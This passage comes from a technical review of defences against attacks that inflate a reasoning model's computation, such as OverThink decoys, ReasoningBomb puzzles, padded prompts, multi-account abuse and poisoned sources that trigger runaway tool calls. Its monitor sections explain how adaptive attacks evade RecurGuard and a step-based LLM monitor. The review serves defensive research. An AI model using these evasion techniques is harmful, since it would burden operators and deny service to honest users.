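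Their method calculates the budgets in advance from a known arrival rate and mix of tasks, both of which change during an attack. If an attacker sent only the type of task with the largest budget, the budgets would be too generous unless the operator noticed and recalculated them.

*LASER* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the budget while the server is running. It is designed for small local servers with a single graphics card, which cannot use capacity elsewhere when traffic rises. LASER divides the reasoning into steps, which end when the model writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Like Conformal Thinking, it checks the model's confidence in a trial answer after each step and stops the reasoning if that confidence is above a threshold. The threshold is 0.95 at the target load of ten active requests and falls to about 0.92 at twice that load, so the model can stop a little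 sooner when the server is busy.

LASER also gives each request a maximum number of steps. With the researchers' default settings, it is

max(2, ⌊10 × f × min(1, 10/L)⌋)

where L is the number of active requests, f is a factor for the apparent difficulty of the prompt, and the brackets mean rounding down. When L rises above ten, the allowance shrinks in proportion. For prompts with f = 1, ten requests get 10 steps each and twenty requests get 5 each, which makes 100 steps in both cases. A limit like this restrains the total as well as the individual request, at least until about 50 requests are active and every one of them is down to the minimum of two steps.

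A step has no fixed length, so a malicious prompt could use many tokens in a few steps by leading the model to write long passages without a transition word. The only limit on tokens was the maximum generation length of 16,384. LASER also estimates difficulty from the length of the prompt, with f rising from 0.6 for prompts of up to 50 tokens to 1.5 for prompts of 275 or more, so an attacker could get two and a half times the allowance by padding a short prompt. Because L counts all active requests, a flood of malicious ones would also shorten the reasoning for honest users, giving them faster but perhaps worse answers.

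Tang and colleagues measured processing times on ordinary questions, not hostile prompts, and then simulated the queue. In one test using competition mathematics questions, traffic rose from one request per second to five for ten minutes and then fell back, which shows what happens when demand exceeds capacity. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, average latency was 405 seconds with no early exit, 164 seconds with a fixed threshold of 0.95 and 134 seconds with LASER. Only 17.6% of requests met the 30-second deadline with LASER, compared with 12% for the fixed threshold. The server completed about 0.3 requests per second, and switching off reasoning entirely raised this only to 0.59. No reasoning budget could have let it keep up with five requests per second, so it would have had to reject some of them.

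LASER's savings also came with some loss of accuracy. On the study's other model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it was 1.4 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the fixed threshold.

*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) introduces CLEAR, which divides a fixed token budget across a batch of requests. It gives no tokens to requests where the expected benefit of reasoning is too small to justify using them, and reallocates those tokens to requests they are more likely to help. This limits the batch's total token use however many of its requests are malicious. CLEAR might give few or no tokens to a puzzle that looks unsolvable, but a puzzle that looked solvable with a little more work would take tokens from honest users. The published gains are for ordinary questions.

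### Separate pools for short and long requests

An operator can also run long and short requests on separate servers. *Token-Budget-Aware Pool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Inference* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a group of servers into two pools. The short pool accepts only requests with few total tokens, so each server can handle many at once. Servers in the long pool keep the full context length and handle fewer requests at once. A router estimates each request's total token budget and sends the request to the appropriate pool.

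Operators commonly configure every server for the longest possible request, although Chen and colleagues say 80–95% of requests are short. Their method, which aims to save money, needed 17–39% fewer GPU instances on recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure and a public chatbot site. The test used Llama-3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, and the traffic included no deliberate attack.

Sending a long request to the short pool does more harm than sending a short request to the long pool. According to *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026), the first mistake forces the server to interrupt work already in progress, whereas the second only wastes some capacity. The router therefore estimates request lengths on the high side and sends borderline requests to the long pool.

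Separate pools help security by isolating long requests from short ones. If the short pool enforces its maximum length, a ReasoningBomb puzzle either stops there after a small number of tokens or goes to the long pool, where it cannot delay people with short questions. The router has to sort requests by total token budget rather than prompt length, because a 60-token puzzle looks like a short request until the model starts reasoning.

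The damage then falls on legitimate users with long requests. Suppose 10% of all requests are malicious and 10% of the ordinary ones are long. The long pool then receives 10 malicious requests for every 9 legitimate ones. Users with short questions may notice nothing, but those who need long reasoning get worse service than they would in a shared pool with the same total capacity.

### Lowering the priority of expensive users

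All the methods above treat an attacker's request like any other request of the same apparent size. In *PD3F*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish between users. Their Pluggable and Dynamic DoS-Defense Framework first schedules requests according to each user's record, then shortens the responses of users with a bad record.

After each response, PD3F records the running time, peak use of memory and graphics chips, and input and output lengths. It turns these into two scores, together called the Resource Index. The consumption index measures how much the request used compared with an average ordinary one. The tendency index measures how closely its overall pattern resembles ordinary requests, so that a long document with a normal answer does not count as an attack merely because it uses a lot of resources.

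PD3F gives every user a reputation score. Normal-looking requests that use little computation raise it, and requests that fall outside the normal range on both indices lower it by an amount that grows with the computation they use. The server takes its next requests from the users with the highest scores. Users who have waited a long time gradually regain their original score, so PD3F delays a suspected attacker without blocking the account permanently.

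The second stage sets a soft limit on output length for each user:

limit = L_min + (S / S₀)(L_max − L_min)

S is the user's current score, S₀ is the score given to new users, L_max is the system's maximum and L_min is twice the average response length. Once a response passes this limit, PD3F makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, especially if the text is repetitive. In a demonstration with a limit of 1,000 tokens, attack responses that had previously run to 4,096 tokens ended at around 1,000.

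Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. None was a reasoning model, and the maximum output was 4,096 tokens. They tested the defence against three attacks. AutoDoS uses elaborate prompts with many demands, GCG-DoS uses optimised gibberish, and P-DoS poisons the fine-tuning data. In the main experiment, ten ordinary users sent five requests each. The researchers had the server process one request at a time to maximise the effect of the defence.

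The main claim for PD3F is that it improves users' "access capacity by up to 500%" during an attack, measured by the number of ordinary requests completed per unit of time. The figure comes from AutoDoS, where throughput was nearly 500% higher than with a server that takes requests in order of arrival, which lets a single long request block everyone behind it. Taken literally, that is almost six times as high, though people sometimes write 500% when they mean five times. Both servers were under attack, so the figure does not mean that the service could handle five times its normal traffic.

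Round-robin scheduling, which takes turns between users, is a fairer comparison because it already stops one user from monopolising the queue. PD3F's advantage over it under AutoDoS was about 200%. PD3F's throughput for all requests, including malicious ones, was 2.6 times that of the arrival-order server on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but only 23% higher on the largest Qwen model.

Both the reputation system and the output suppression contributed. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model under AutoDoS, replacing the reputation system with round-robin scheduling cut ordinary throughput from 0.26 to 0.09. Removing the output suppression made total processing take 3.6 times as long.

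Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that PD3F preserves normal performance when nobody is attacking holds for most of the models, but on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, throughput was 0.38, compared with 0.63 when requests were served in order, a loss of 40%. They also report very few false alarms, since at most 6.6% of the requests PD3F flagged were harmless. This "false prediction rate" doesn't measure the share of harmless requests that were flagged, which is what an ordinary user would want to know.

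PD3F might do much worse with reasoning models. The researchers describe a category of requests that use a lot of compute but otherwise resemble ordinary ones, and suggest that it could include legitimate requests for long text. No such request appeared in their experiments. On a reasoning service, genuine mathematics problems might fall into this category, along with puzzles designed to look like them. The suppression stage would also need to change, because an end-of-sequence token in the middle of the reasoning would end the response before the model gave an answer.

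A more basic weakness of the reputation system is that it can identify a compute-heavy request only after processing it. A new account starts with a full score and the maximum output length, so someone with many accounts could use each one for a few such requests and then move on. With OverThink, the hostile text arrives through an innocent user's request, so the victim would lose reputation instead of the attacker.

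### Many accounts, turns and tool calls

A limit on each request leaves the number of requests open. If N accounts each send R requests an hour, each request leads to K calls to the model, and each call has a limit of B tokens, then the most that they can use in an hour is

N × R × K × B

If 50 accounts each send 20 requests an hour, and each request makes one call with a 10,000-token limit, they can use at most 10 million tokens an hour, which costs $100 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million. If the service is an agent that makes 30 calls per request, the maximum rises to $3,000 an hour, even though every call stays within its limit. The operator has to limit the number of accounts, requests per account, calls per request and tokens per call, or limit the total directly.

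Long conversations cause the same problem because each turn costs more than the last. OWASP's example of a 100-turn conversation would cost about $25 if the cost per turn rose steadily. SC Media quotes OWASP's warning that many such sessions can cost hundreds of dollars.

Forcepoint's simulated research agent had the same problem with tool calls. Without limits, a poisoned source led it to make 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10, while the protected agent made one call, which cost $0.02. The protected agent had limits on the number of calls and the layers of follow-up topics it could pursue, as well as a circuit breaker that stops a run when tasks multiply too quickly.

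The 500-to-one contrast is weak evidence of the size of the risk. Forcepoint, a security vendor, chose both the 500-call ceiling and the price of $0.02 per call for the demonstration, and the agent used a simulated lookup instead of a live website. A ceiling of 5,000 calls would have produced a bill of $100. One call may also be too few for the protected agent to do any useful research. The simulation does show how a limit on each call can fail to control the total cost, since each lookup was cheap and the expense came from the number of lookups.

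If each lookup returned five new topics and the agent followed them through four layers, it would make 781 calls, counting the first. A fifth layer would bring the total to 3,906. Limiting the number of layers helps, but a source that returned 50 topics per lookup would still cause more than 2,500 calls within two layers. The agent therefore also needs a limit on total calls.

Forcepoint recommends a hard spending cap for each API key, the credential a customer's software uses to access a model. A cap limits the total bill across accounts, turns and tools, as long as all the usage goes through that key. But it can also turn a denial-of-wallet attack, which runs up the bill, into a denial of service. If a company's public chatbot runs on one key, an attacker who uses up the day's allowance makes the chatbot unavailable to everyone else for the rest of the day. Separate allowances for each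 user would limit that damage, although an attacker with enough accounts could still exhaust the total.

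## Can a service detect runaway reasoning while it is being generated?

Token limits and spending caps apply whether or not the model's reasoning is useful. A monitor that recognised useless reasoning as the model generated it could stop an attack after a few hundred tokens and still let the model finish a genuine mathematics problem. The limits and caps would then only have to stop useless reasoning that the monitor missed.

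### Early exit on ordinary requests

Early exit ends the reasoning before its limit when a signal suggests that more is not useful. Dynamic Early Exit (DEER), a 2025 method, uses the model's confidence as the signal. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups it with methods that stop the reasoning once a trial answer looks reliable enough, as LASER and Conformal Thinking do.

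Guan and colleagues' own method, RPDI-EE, needs no trial answers. It uses the entropy of each token, a measure of the model's uncertainty that Conformal Thinking can also use. The researchers examined 45.9 million tokens generated by three DeepSeek models. The 60% with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, and the tokens with the highest entropy were mainly words such as "Wait" and "But", which often introduce a change of direction. A rise in average entropy therefore suggests that the model is changing direction more often. RPDI-EE looks for such a rise with a ratio, the Reasoning Path Deviation Index:

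RPDI = (average entropy of the last W tokens) / (average entropy of all reasoning tokens so far)

The best settings in the tests were W = 512 and a threshold of 2. If the whole trace averages 0.2 and the last 512 tokens average 0.45, the ratio is 2.25, which is above the threshold, so the software forces the model to answer.

Guan and colleagues tested both methods on eight open models. In their results table, DEER shortened responses by about 13% on average and raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. RPDI-EE shortened them by only 4% but raised accuracy by 4.3 points (3.9 in the paper's text). RPDI-EE is therefore more useful for improving answers than for saving computation.

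The benchmarks contained ordinary mathematics and science questions, so the comparison doesn't test either method under attack. DEER might help against an OverThink decoy, because the user's question is often easy and the model could be confident of the answer long before it finishes the decoy. But a puzzle that keeps the model unsure could prevent an early stop, as with Conformal Thinking, and DEER's trial answers would add to the computation.

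RPDI-EE has a different weakness because it reacts to changes within the trace. If an attack keeps the entropy at 0.45 from the first token, the ratio stays at 1. A model stuck repeating one sentence may also become more certain of each next word, which would lower the ratio.

### How RecurGuard works

Aziz and Kibria (2026), in *RecurGuard*, present a monitor designed for attacks. When a model works on a decoy, its reasoning tends to stay far from the user's question and keep returning to things it has already written. RecurGuard looks for both signs together:

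1. It divides the reasoning into chunks of 64 words as the model generates them.
2. A small language model converts each chunk, and the user's question, into a list of 384 numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and a similarity of 1 means that two embeddings are identical.
3. For recurrence, RecurGuard calculates what share of the previous 20 chunks have a similarity above 0.70 to the new one. A share above 20% is anomalous.
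4. For growth into new content, it calculates how much the new chunk increases the average distance between the chunks' embeddings. An increase below 0.01 is anomalous.
5. For progress towards the query, it compares the new chunk with the question and with all the earlier chunks. A score below −0.738 is anomalous.
6. If all three measures are anomalous for three chunks in a row, RecurGuard stops the generation. One normal chunk resets the count.

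The progress score is

TP = a − r

where a is the chunk's similarity to the question and r is its similarity to the earlier chunk that it most resembles. Suppose that a user asks about a historical battle and a planted decoy makes the model solve a Sudoku. A chunk about the Sudoku might have a similarity of 0.05 to the question and 0.85 to an earlier chunk, which gives a score of −0.80 and counts as anomalous. When a model summarises an article, a chunk may also be far from the short instruction "Summarise this article", say 0.10. But it covers a new part of the article, so its similarity to the earlier chunks might be 0.50. The score is then −0.40, which is normal.

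RecurGuard can't flag the first two chunks, so the earliest possible alarm comes at the end of the fifth chunk, after 320 words.

### Detection and false positives

The main tests used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Besides OverThink, Aziz and Kibria used ExtendAttack, which rewrites the user's question as coded characters and tells the model to decode them one by one before answering. They compared RecurGuard with several simpler filters, including one that flags any output longer than 99% of the ordinary outputs in a calibration set:

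| Test | RecurGuard | Token-count filter |
|---|---|---|
| OverThink attacks detected | 99% | 100% |
| ExtendAttack attacks detected | 92% | 100% |
| False positives, SQuAD questions | 0% | 1% |
| False positives, HumanEval code tasks | 1% | 69% |
| False positives, GSM8K word problems | 0% | 0% |
| False positives, news summaries | 0% | 0% |

RecurGuard cut the output from detected OverThink attacks by about 92%. Without it, the attack raised the average output from 357 tokens to 8,155, or 22.8 times as many. With 99% of attacks detected, the average would fall to roughly 730 tokens, twice the ordinary number. If 10% of requests were malicious, their share of the computation would fall from 72% to about 18%.

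The token-count filter's 69% false positive rate on code comes from a somewhat unfair comparison with RecurGuard. Aziz and Kibria set the filter's threshold on short question-answering outputs and then applied it to code, which is usually longer, whereas they set RecurGuard's thresholds on a mixture that included code, mathematics and summaries. An operator who set a separate token threshold for a coding product would presumably get far fewer false positives.

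RecurGuard's own false positive rates are also less certain than they look. The 0% on SQuAD comes from 150 questions not used for calibration, with a statistical upper bound of 2.5%. But ordinary SQuAD outputs averaged 357 tokens, perhaps 270 words, so many of them would have ended before an alarm was possible. For each of the other tasks, the researchers used 30 of the 100 examples to set thresholds that gave no false positives on those 30, so the one false positive on code must have come from the other 70. None of the tasks was competition mathematics, where a model may legitimately check the same calculation several times.

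Even a 1% false positive rate can matter a great deal when attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, a monitor that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of legitimate requests will stop about ten legitimate requests for every attack it catches.

A correct alarm can also harm a user. If the server stops the model's reasoning during an OverThink attack, the innocent user gets no answer unless the server forces the model to give one at that point.

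### Attacks designed to avoid the alarm

Aziz and Kibria also tested adaptive attacks, which they designed with knowledge of the defence. One used topical decoys, puzzles that borrow vocabulary from the user's question. Another used filler that stayed close to the user's actual task. They ran each attack 100 times on the same 7-billion-parameter model, with RecurGuard and a companion called the Query Drift Monitor, which measures how far the final output is from the question:

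| Attack | Amplification | Missed by RecurGuard | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink, unrelated decoy | 22.8 | 1% | 0% |
| Topical decoy | 11.9 | 79% | About 50% |
| Task-aligned filler | 2.2 | 100% | 100% |

The joint miss rate of about 50% for topical decoys overstates how well the servers are protected. The Query Drift Monitor can examine an output only after the model has finished it, so its detections save no computation. RecurGuard's miss rate of 79% is the relevant figure for server load. Even if RecurGuard saved 92% of the output on every topical attack it caught, the average amplification would fall only from 11.9 to 9.6.

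The token-count filter caught 94% of the topical decoys, because changing the vocabulary did not make the output short. A service whose ordinary requests are all short could therefore do better with a simple token count than with RecurGuard.

Full evasion came at a high price for the attacker, since amplification fell from 22.8 to 2.2. Aziz and Kibria explain this with a theorem. From the definition of the progress score, a chunk avoids the progress alarm only if

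a ≥ r − 0.738

An attacker therefore has to keep the reasoning close to the question or stop it from repeating itself. In the experiment, reasoning that stayed close to the question tended to reach an answer and end.

The theorem does not prove that this must happen, because it rearranges the alarm condition and contains nothing about the number of tokens. Even a chunk that repeats an earlier one word for word (r = 1) avoids the alarm if its similarity to the question is at least 0.262. By this formula, a model could repeat the same vaguely relevant paragraph until it reached the hard limit, and RecurGuard would not stop it.

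An attacker can keep resetting the count by making one chunk in every three look normal, so up to two thirds of the trace could be plainly anomalous without an alarm. RecurGuard also requires all three measures to be anomalous, so the attacker only needs to make one of them look normal. In the main OverThink test, the progress score alone gave the same 99% detection and 0% false positives as the full system, so the other two measures added nothing.

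Aziz and Kibria describe their theoretical results as "explanatory and falsifiable, not universal security proofs". The experimental support comes from one handwritten attack on one small model. An attacker could instead train a model to write decoys that keep amplification high without setting off the alarm, much as ReasoningBomb trains one to write puzzles. With topical decoys, the attack can already evade the monitor most of the time and keep half its amplification.

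### Using a second language model as the monitor

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Reasoning Safety Monitor, which uses a second language model to check the first model's reasoning. Each time the first model finishes a step, marked by a blank line, the monitor receives the problem and all the steps so far. Its prompt describes nine kinds of error, including reasoning loops and drifting from the goal. If the monitor finds an error in the latest step, the system stops the first model.

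In tests on 100 common-sense questions, the researchers calculated the ratio of attacked to ordinary reasoning tokens for each question and then took the average. The Deadlock attack manipulates a model's internal representation of a token to trap it in repetition:

| Model and attack | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters, OverThink | 3.39 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters, Deadlock | 33.86 | 0.11 |
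| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, OverThink | 29.74 | 0.26 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Deadlock | 16.85 | 4.69 |

The reductions are large, but a ratio below 1 means the model generated less reasoning than it normally needs for the same question. At 0.11, it generated about a ninth of the usual amount, so the user probably got no useful answer.

The ratios also exclude the compute used by the monitor. If a trace has 20 steps of 100 tokens each, the monitor reads 100 tokens after the first step, 200 after the second and so on. It reads 21,000 tokens in total to check a 2,000-token trace. Reading tokens takes less compute than generating them, and the server can reuse some earlier results, but an attack that prolongs the reasoning also increases the monitor's workload.

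A monitor that uses blank lines to separate reasoning steps can detect a loop too late if the loop contains none. In one run, Phi-4-mini-reasoning looped without producing any blank lines, so the monitor treated the whole loop as a single step. It detected the problem too late and then tried to quote the entire loop in its report. The request took 50.06 seconds, compared with 41.92 without the monitor. An attacker who knew the rule could try to cause this by asking for reasoning in one continuous paragraph. Checking after a fixed number of tokens would avoid relying on blank lines.

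Wang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 1.04% on 193 correct solutions to mathematics questions. They measured this rate on a version of the monitor that used Gemini-3-Flash, not the GPT-4o version used in the attack tests. They claim in the paper's summary that the system resists adaptive attacks, but in the discussion they list this as a question for further investigation.

### Changing the model's attention

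Several of the researchers behind PD3F took a different approach with RADAR, which they introduced in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). RADAR tries to steer the model back to normal reasoning and lets it continue. It sorts reasoning into four states:

- **Direct answering:** The model follows one line of work to an answer without going back.
- **Effective reflection:** It reconsiders its work between one and five times, makes progress by doing so and then answers.
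- **Excessive reflection:** It reconsiders more than five times after it already has a complete solution and adds little that is new.
- **Persistent looping:** It repeats the same or nearly the same text until it reaches the token limit.

In one example of excessive reflection, a model had to explain why a bag of sweets weighed 1,937 grams. It correctly calculated a weight of 2,600 grams and then kept proposing reasons for the mismatch, such as a misprinted number or missing chocolate bars. It stopped on its own after 2,583 tokens.

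RADAR identifies the state from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. It measures the share of attention that goes to the prompt rather than the generated text. It also takes the tokens that appear in both and measures how similarly the model distributes its attention among them in each. On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this similarity averaged 0.81 for direct answering, 0.71 for effective reflection, 0.39 for loops and 0.12 for excessive reflection.

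A simple classifier combines these measurements with the length of the trace. It chose the right state 89.8% of the time on average across five models, and it often gave early warning of successful attacks. On questions that lacked information needed to answer them, the combined probability it gave the two harmful states reached 50% after about 450 tokens, while visible repetition began after about 4,450.

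RADAR checks the state when the total length reaches 256 tokens, 512, 1,024 and so on. If it gives one of the harmful states a probability above 50%, it starts to correct the attention in selected layers of the model. It moves the prompt's share of attention towards the level found in normal traces of the same length. It also reduces the attention on generated tokens that have become too prominent and spreads the difference over the others. The correction continues until the reasoning ends. Because the length doubles between checks, a problem that develops just after the check at 4,096 tokens can go undetected until the check at 8,192.

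Across the five models, the average loop rate under attack fell from 37.0% to 27.2%, so nearly three quarters of the loops remained (the paper's conclusion gives the starting figure as 36.8%). The effect depended heavily on the attack. For LoopLLM, which adds a specially designed string to the prompt, the rate fell from 34.4% to 12.8%. For the questions with missing information, it fell only from 60.8% to 52.8%. Writing those questions takes no technical skill, and an ordinary user could easily ask one by mistake.

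With RADAR, average accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%. It fell by 0.8 points on one model and rose by between 1.6 and 10.4 points on the others. The percentages all move in steps of 0.8, which suggests about 125 questions per model, so some of the change may be due to chance. If the gains are real, RADAR must have classified some ordinary requests as harmful, because otherwise it doesn't change the model's attention.

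An appendix compares RADAR with two other defences on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. AUSteer adjusts selected values inside the model, and the other method blocks any sequence of three tokens that has already appeared:

| Defence | Loop rate under attack | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| RADAR | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| AUSteer | 37.3% | 66.4% |
| Blocking repeated sequences | 0.0% | 58.4% |

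AUSteer did slightly better than RADAR on both measures. Blocking repeated sequences eliminated the loops but lowered accuracy by 8 points, and a model may still ramble without repeating itself until it reaches the limit.

Zhang and colleagues criticise token budgets for cutting off useful reasoning, but they don't compare RADAR with any budget method. Every run already had a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and they measured the defence by counting loops, not tokens saved. The results therefore can't show whether RADAR would reduce the load more than a lower limit. They also report no attack designed to avoid RADAR.

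### Why ReasoningBomb may be harder to detect

In ReasoningBomb, Liu and colleagues report that 99.8% of their puzzles passed a detector that examined the prompt, 98.7% passed one that examined the output, and 98.4% passed both. These results seem to conflict with RecurGuard's 99% detection rate, but they apply only to the detectors in that study. Neither RecurGuard's developers nor RADAR's tested their detector against ReasoningBomb, so the figures don't show whether either would catch its puzzles.

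RecurGuard may do worse against ReasoningBomb than against OverThink, because OverThink gives the model a task unrelated to the user's question and RecurGuard measures the distance between the two. With ReasoningBomb, the attacker's puzzle is the question, so reasoning about it stays on the subject however long it continues. A similarity of 0.262 is enough to prevent an alarm, even when the text repeats exactly.

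RADAR does not depend on a separate question, so it might detect when work on the puzzle turns into excessive reflection. But Liu and colleagues aimed to produce reasoning that resembles genuine problem solving rather than mechanical loops. If the model keeps finding new possibilities to examine, its reasoning may fit RADAR's definition of effective reflection for a long time. A monitor can hardly classify such work as useless without judging whether the puzzle was worth solving.

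### What a customer cannot see

The monitors need different kinds of access while the model is generating:

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| DEER | Ability to pause the reasoning and obtain a trial answer |
| RPDI-EE | Probabilities of all the possible next tokens |
| RecurGuard | Text of the reasoning |
| Reasoning Safety Monitor | Text of the reasoning, divided into steps |
| RADAR | Attention weights and the ability to change them |

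A provider that runs its own model can have all of this, even if it hides the reasoning from customers, but a business that uses a model through another company's interface may have none of it, even though it pays for every token.

Some interfaces show only a summary of the reasoning. Aziz and Kibria tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, on which OverThink increased the output 21.3 times. RecurGuard detected only 5 of 30 attacks. A summary can reduce thousands of words of repeated Sudoku steps to a sentence or two, which removes the recurrence that RecurGuard looks for, and lowering the thresholds would not restore the missing text. The summary may also be too short to fill the five chunks needed for an alarm.

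With Claude Opus 4.7, the interface returned empty reasoning blocks, so RecurGuard had nothing to analyse. A customer can't use the reasoning to decide whether to stop the model, because they can't see whether it is looping, working on a decoy or solving the user's problem. In the three attacks the researchers tried, the model used its whole allowance and gave no answer. The attacks cost about 40 cents each on average, compared with 0.23 cents for an ordinary request, but three runs are too few to estimate a typical cost.

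The Query Drift Monitor still works in these conditions because it needs only the final output. It flagged all 30 attacks on Sonnet 4.5 and all three on Opus 4.7, where an empty answer counts as suspicious by definition. It also flagged 89% of legitimate news summaries on the 7-billion-parameter model, because a good summary resembles the article more than the instruction to summarise it. An alert after the output is finished can help a customer find and remove the document that contains the decoy before the next request, but the provider has already done the work and charged for it.

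## What happens when a model skips reasoning steps?

Step skipping is meant to prevent a model from generating unnecessary text, whereas a monitor can act only after the model has started to waste tokens. The term covers three operations: dropping individual tokens that add little, dropping whole steps, and training a model to write shorter reasoning from the start.

Take a short problem. A shop receives 17 boxes of 24 pens, throws away 58 broken pens and sells the rest in packs of 5. How many packs can it sell? A model might reason like this:

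1. First, 17 boxes of 24 pens make 408 pens.
2. Let me check that: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which makes 408. **(redundant check)**
3. Throwing away the 58 broken pens leaves 350. **(intermediate result that the answer needs)**

The answer is 350 ÷ 5 = 70 packs. The three operations shorten this reasoning in different ways:

| Operation | Reasoning that remains |
|---|---|
| Dropping tokens | 17 boxes 24 pens 408. check 17 × 20 = 340 17 × 4 = 68 408. away 58 broken leaves 350. |
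| Dropping steps | Lines 1 and 3 in full, with a marker in place of line 2 |
| Learning to write less | 17 × 24 = 408. 408 − 58 = 350. |

Dropping steps removes the check and leaves the other lines unchanged, whereas dropping tokens only shortens it. A model that has learned to write less never produces the longer version. If the 350 were dropped, the model would have to redo the subtraction before dividing by 5, or guess.

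### Deleting steps after the model has written them

If software deletes line 2 after the model writes it, the server has still done the work of generating it. In the linear cost model, L_rp counts every reasoning token the model generates, including those the software later deletes. Reports of "compression" often leave this out.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, use entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty as it wrote each step, to choose which reasoning steps to delete. After the model finishes reasoning, their software splits the text into steps at the blank lines and replaces the lowest-entropy 80% of steps with a skip marker. The model then reads the question and the pruned reasoning, and writes only the answer.

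On MATH-500, pruning shortened the average reasoning trace of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 3,704 tokens to 2,604, with accuracy unchanged at 88.2%. But the model still had to generate the full trace and then read the pruned one, so the request used slightly more compute than it would have without pruning. On the harder AIME 2024 questions, pruning reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 56.7%.

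The theoretical case for deleting low-entropy steps is an inequality:

I(S; A | other steps) ≤ H(S | earlier steps)

The information that step S adds about the answer A, when all the other steps are available, is at most the entropy of S. A step that the model wrote with near certainty has low entropy, so it can add very little information about the answer.

A step that adds no information in this sense can still be useful in a calculation. Since 17 × 24 has only one correct result, a model may write 408 with almost no uncertainty, but it still needs the number for the subtraction. The words "Let me check" may have higher entropy, because the model could easily have continued without them. Pruning by entropy could then keep the redundant check and delete the original calculation. The inequality also applies to the total entropy of a step, whereas Li and colleagues recommend using the average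 per token, so that steps don't score highly just because they are long.

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared selecting sentences by entropy with selecting them at random on six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma and Qwen families. It found that neither low-entropy nor high-entropy sentences were reliably better to keep than random ones. In one test on AIME 2025 that removed half or more of the trace, keeping random sentences preserved 78–90% of the original accuracy, while keeping high-entropy sentences, as Li and colleagues do, preserved 60–89%.

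Li and colleagues found that random deletion did worse than their method, but they compared the two on only 50 questions. The later study isn't an exact replication, because it used different models and removed text without leaving a marker. Still, it shows that anyone who proposes a rule for choosing which steps to remove should compare it with random choice on a large sample.

If a model still answers correctly after steps are pruned from a finished trace, that is only weak evidence that it could skip those steps while generating. Later steps usually contain the results of earlier ones, so the model may be able to read off the answer after most of the trace is removed. It might not have found the answer without writing the removed steps first.

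### Training a model to skip

Skipping reasoning steps saves computation on the current request only if the model leaves them out as it generates. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, trained two small models, Llama 2 and phi-3-mini, to skip steps on three artificial tasks. They first taught each model to solve problems in a stated number of steps, then asked for solutions with one or two fewer. They added the correct shorter solutions to the full ones and trained again, repeating the process for five rounds.

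At first, 8% of the algebra solutions with one step missing were correct, but by the end more than 90% of the shortened solutions were. On the other two tasks, addition and following a series of turns, the researchers had to supply shortened examples before the model skipped any steps.

They also tested the models on longer problems than those in the training data. For Llama 2, the number of steps changed as follows:

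| Task | Problems like the training data | Longer problems | Longest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | −24% | −15% | −6% |
| Following turns | −8% | −6% | +1% |
| Addition | −49% | −54% | −44% |

The saving shrank or disappeared as the algebra and turns problems got longer. It remained for addition, but the model got more than 95% of the longest additions wrong. Long problems matter here because an attacker who wants a long trace will presumably choose them.

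TokenSkip, which Xia, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced, works on individual tokens:

1. The model solves a set of training problems, and the researchers discard the wrong solutions.
2. A small second model scores the importance of each token in the reasoning.
3. For each solution, the software picks a ratio at random between 0.5 and 1. At 0.7, for example, it keeps the most important 70% of the tokens.
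4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the question, the ratio, the shortened reasoning and the answer.

When the model is in use, the operator adds the chosen ratio after the question, and the model writes in the shortened style. It no longer needs the second model. With a ratio of 0.7, the average time per GSM8K question fell from 5.96 to 4.36 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. TokenSkip removes words within steps and generally keeps all the steps.

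Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on their pruned traces so that it would write the skip markers itself. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers and for skipping at least half of its steps. The model lost a point if its response exceeded 3,500 tokens.

CoT-Valve, from Ma, Wan and colleagues (2025), learns an adjustable change to the model's weights. If θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the change that produces short reasoning, the model runs with

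θ + αΔθ

The operator sets α to control how long the model reasons. At 0 the model reasons at its original length, at 1 it uses the shorter style it learned, and values in between give intermediate lengths. Values above 1 can make the reasoning shorter than anything in the training data.

Ma and colleagues used this control to produce several correct solutions of different lengths for each question, then trained the model on progressively shorter ones. On GSM8K, this gave 94.9% accuracy, compared with 92.2% when they trained only on the shortest solutions.

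All the results below come from ordinary questions:

| Method and model | Questions | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSkip, Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K | 313 → 181 | Fell by less than 0.4 points |
| TokenSkip at 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 213 → 150 | 86.2% → 82.5% |
| TokenSkip at 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 503 → 349 | 48.6% → 46.7% |
| Entropy training, DeepSeek-R1-7B | GSM8K | 298 → 168 | 78.5% → 79.2% |
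| Entropy training, DeepSeek-R1-7B | MATH-500 | 3,704 → 2,439 | 88.2% → 85.0% |
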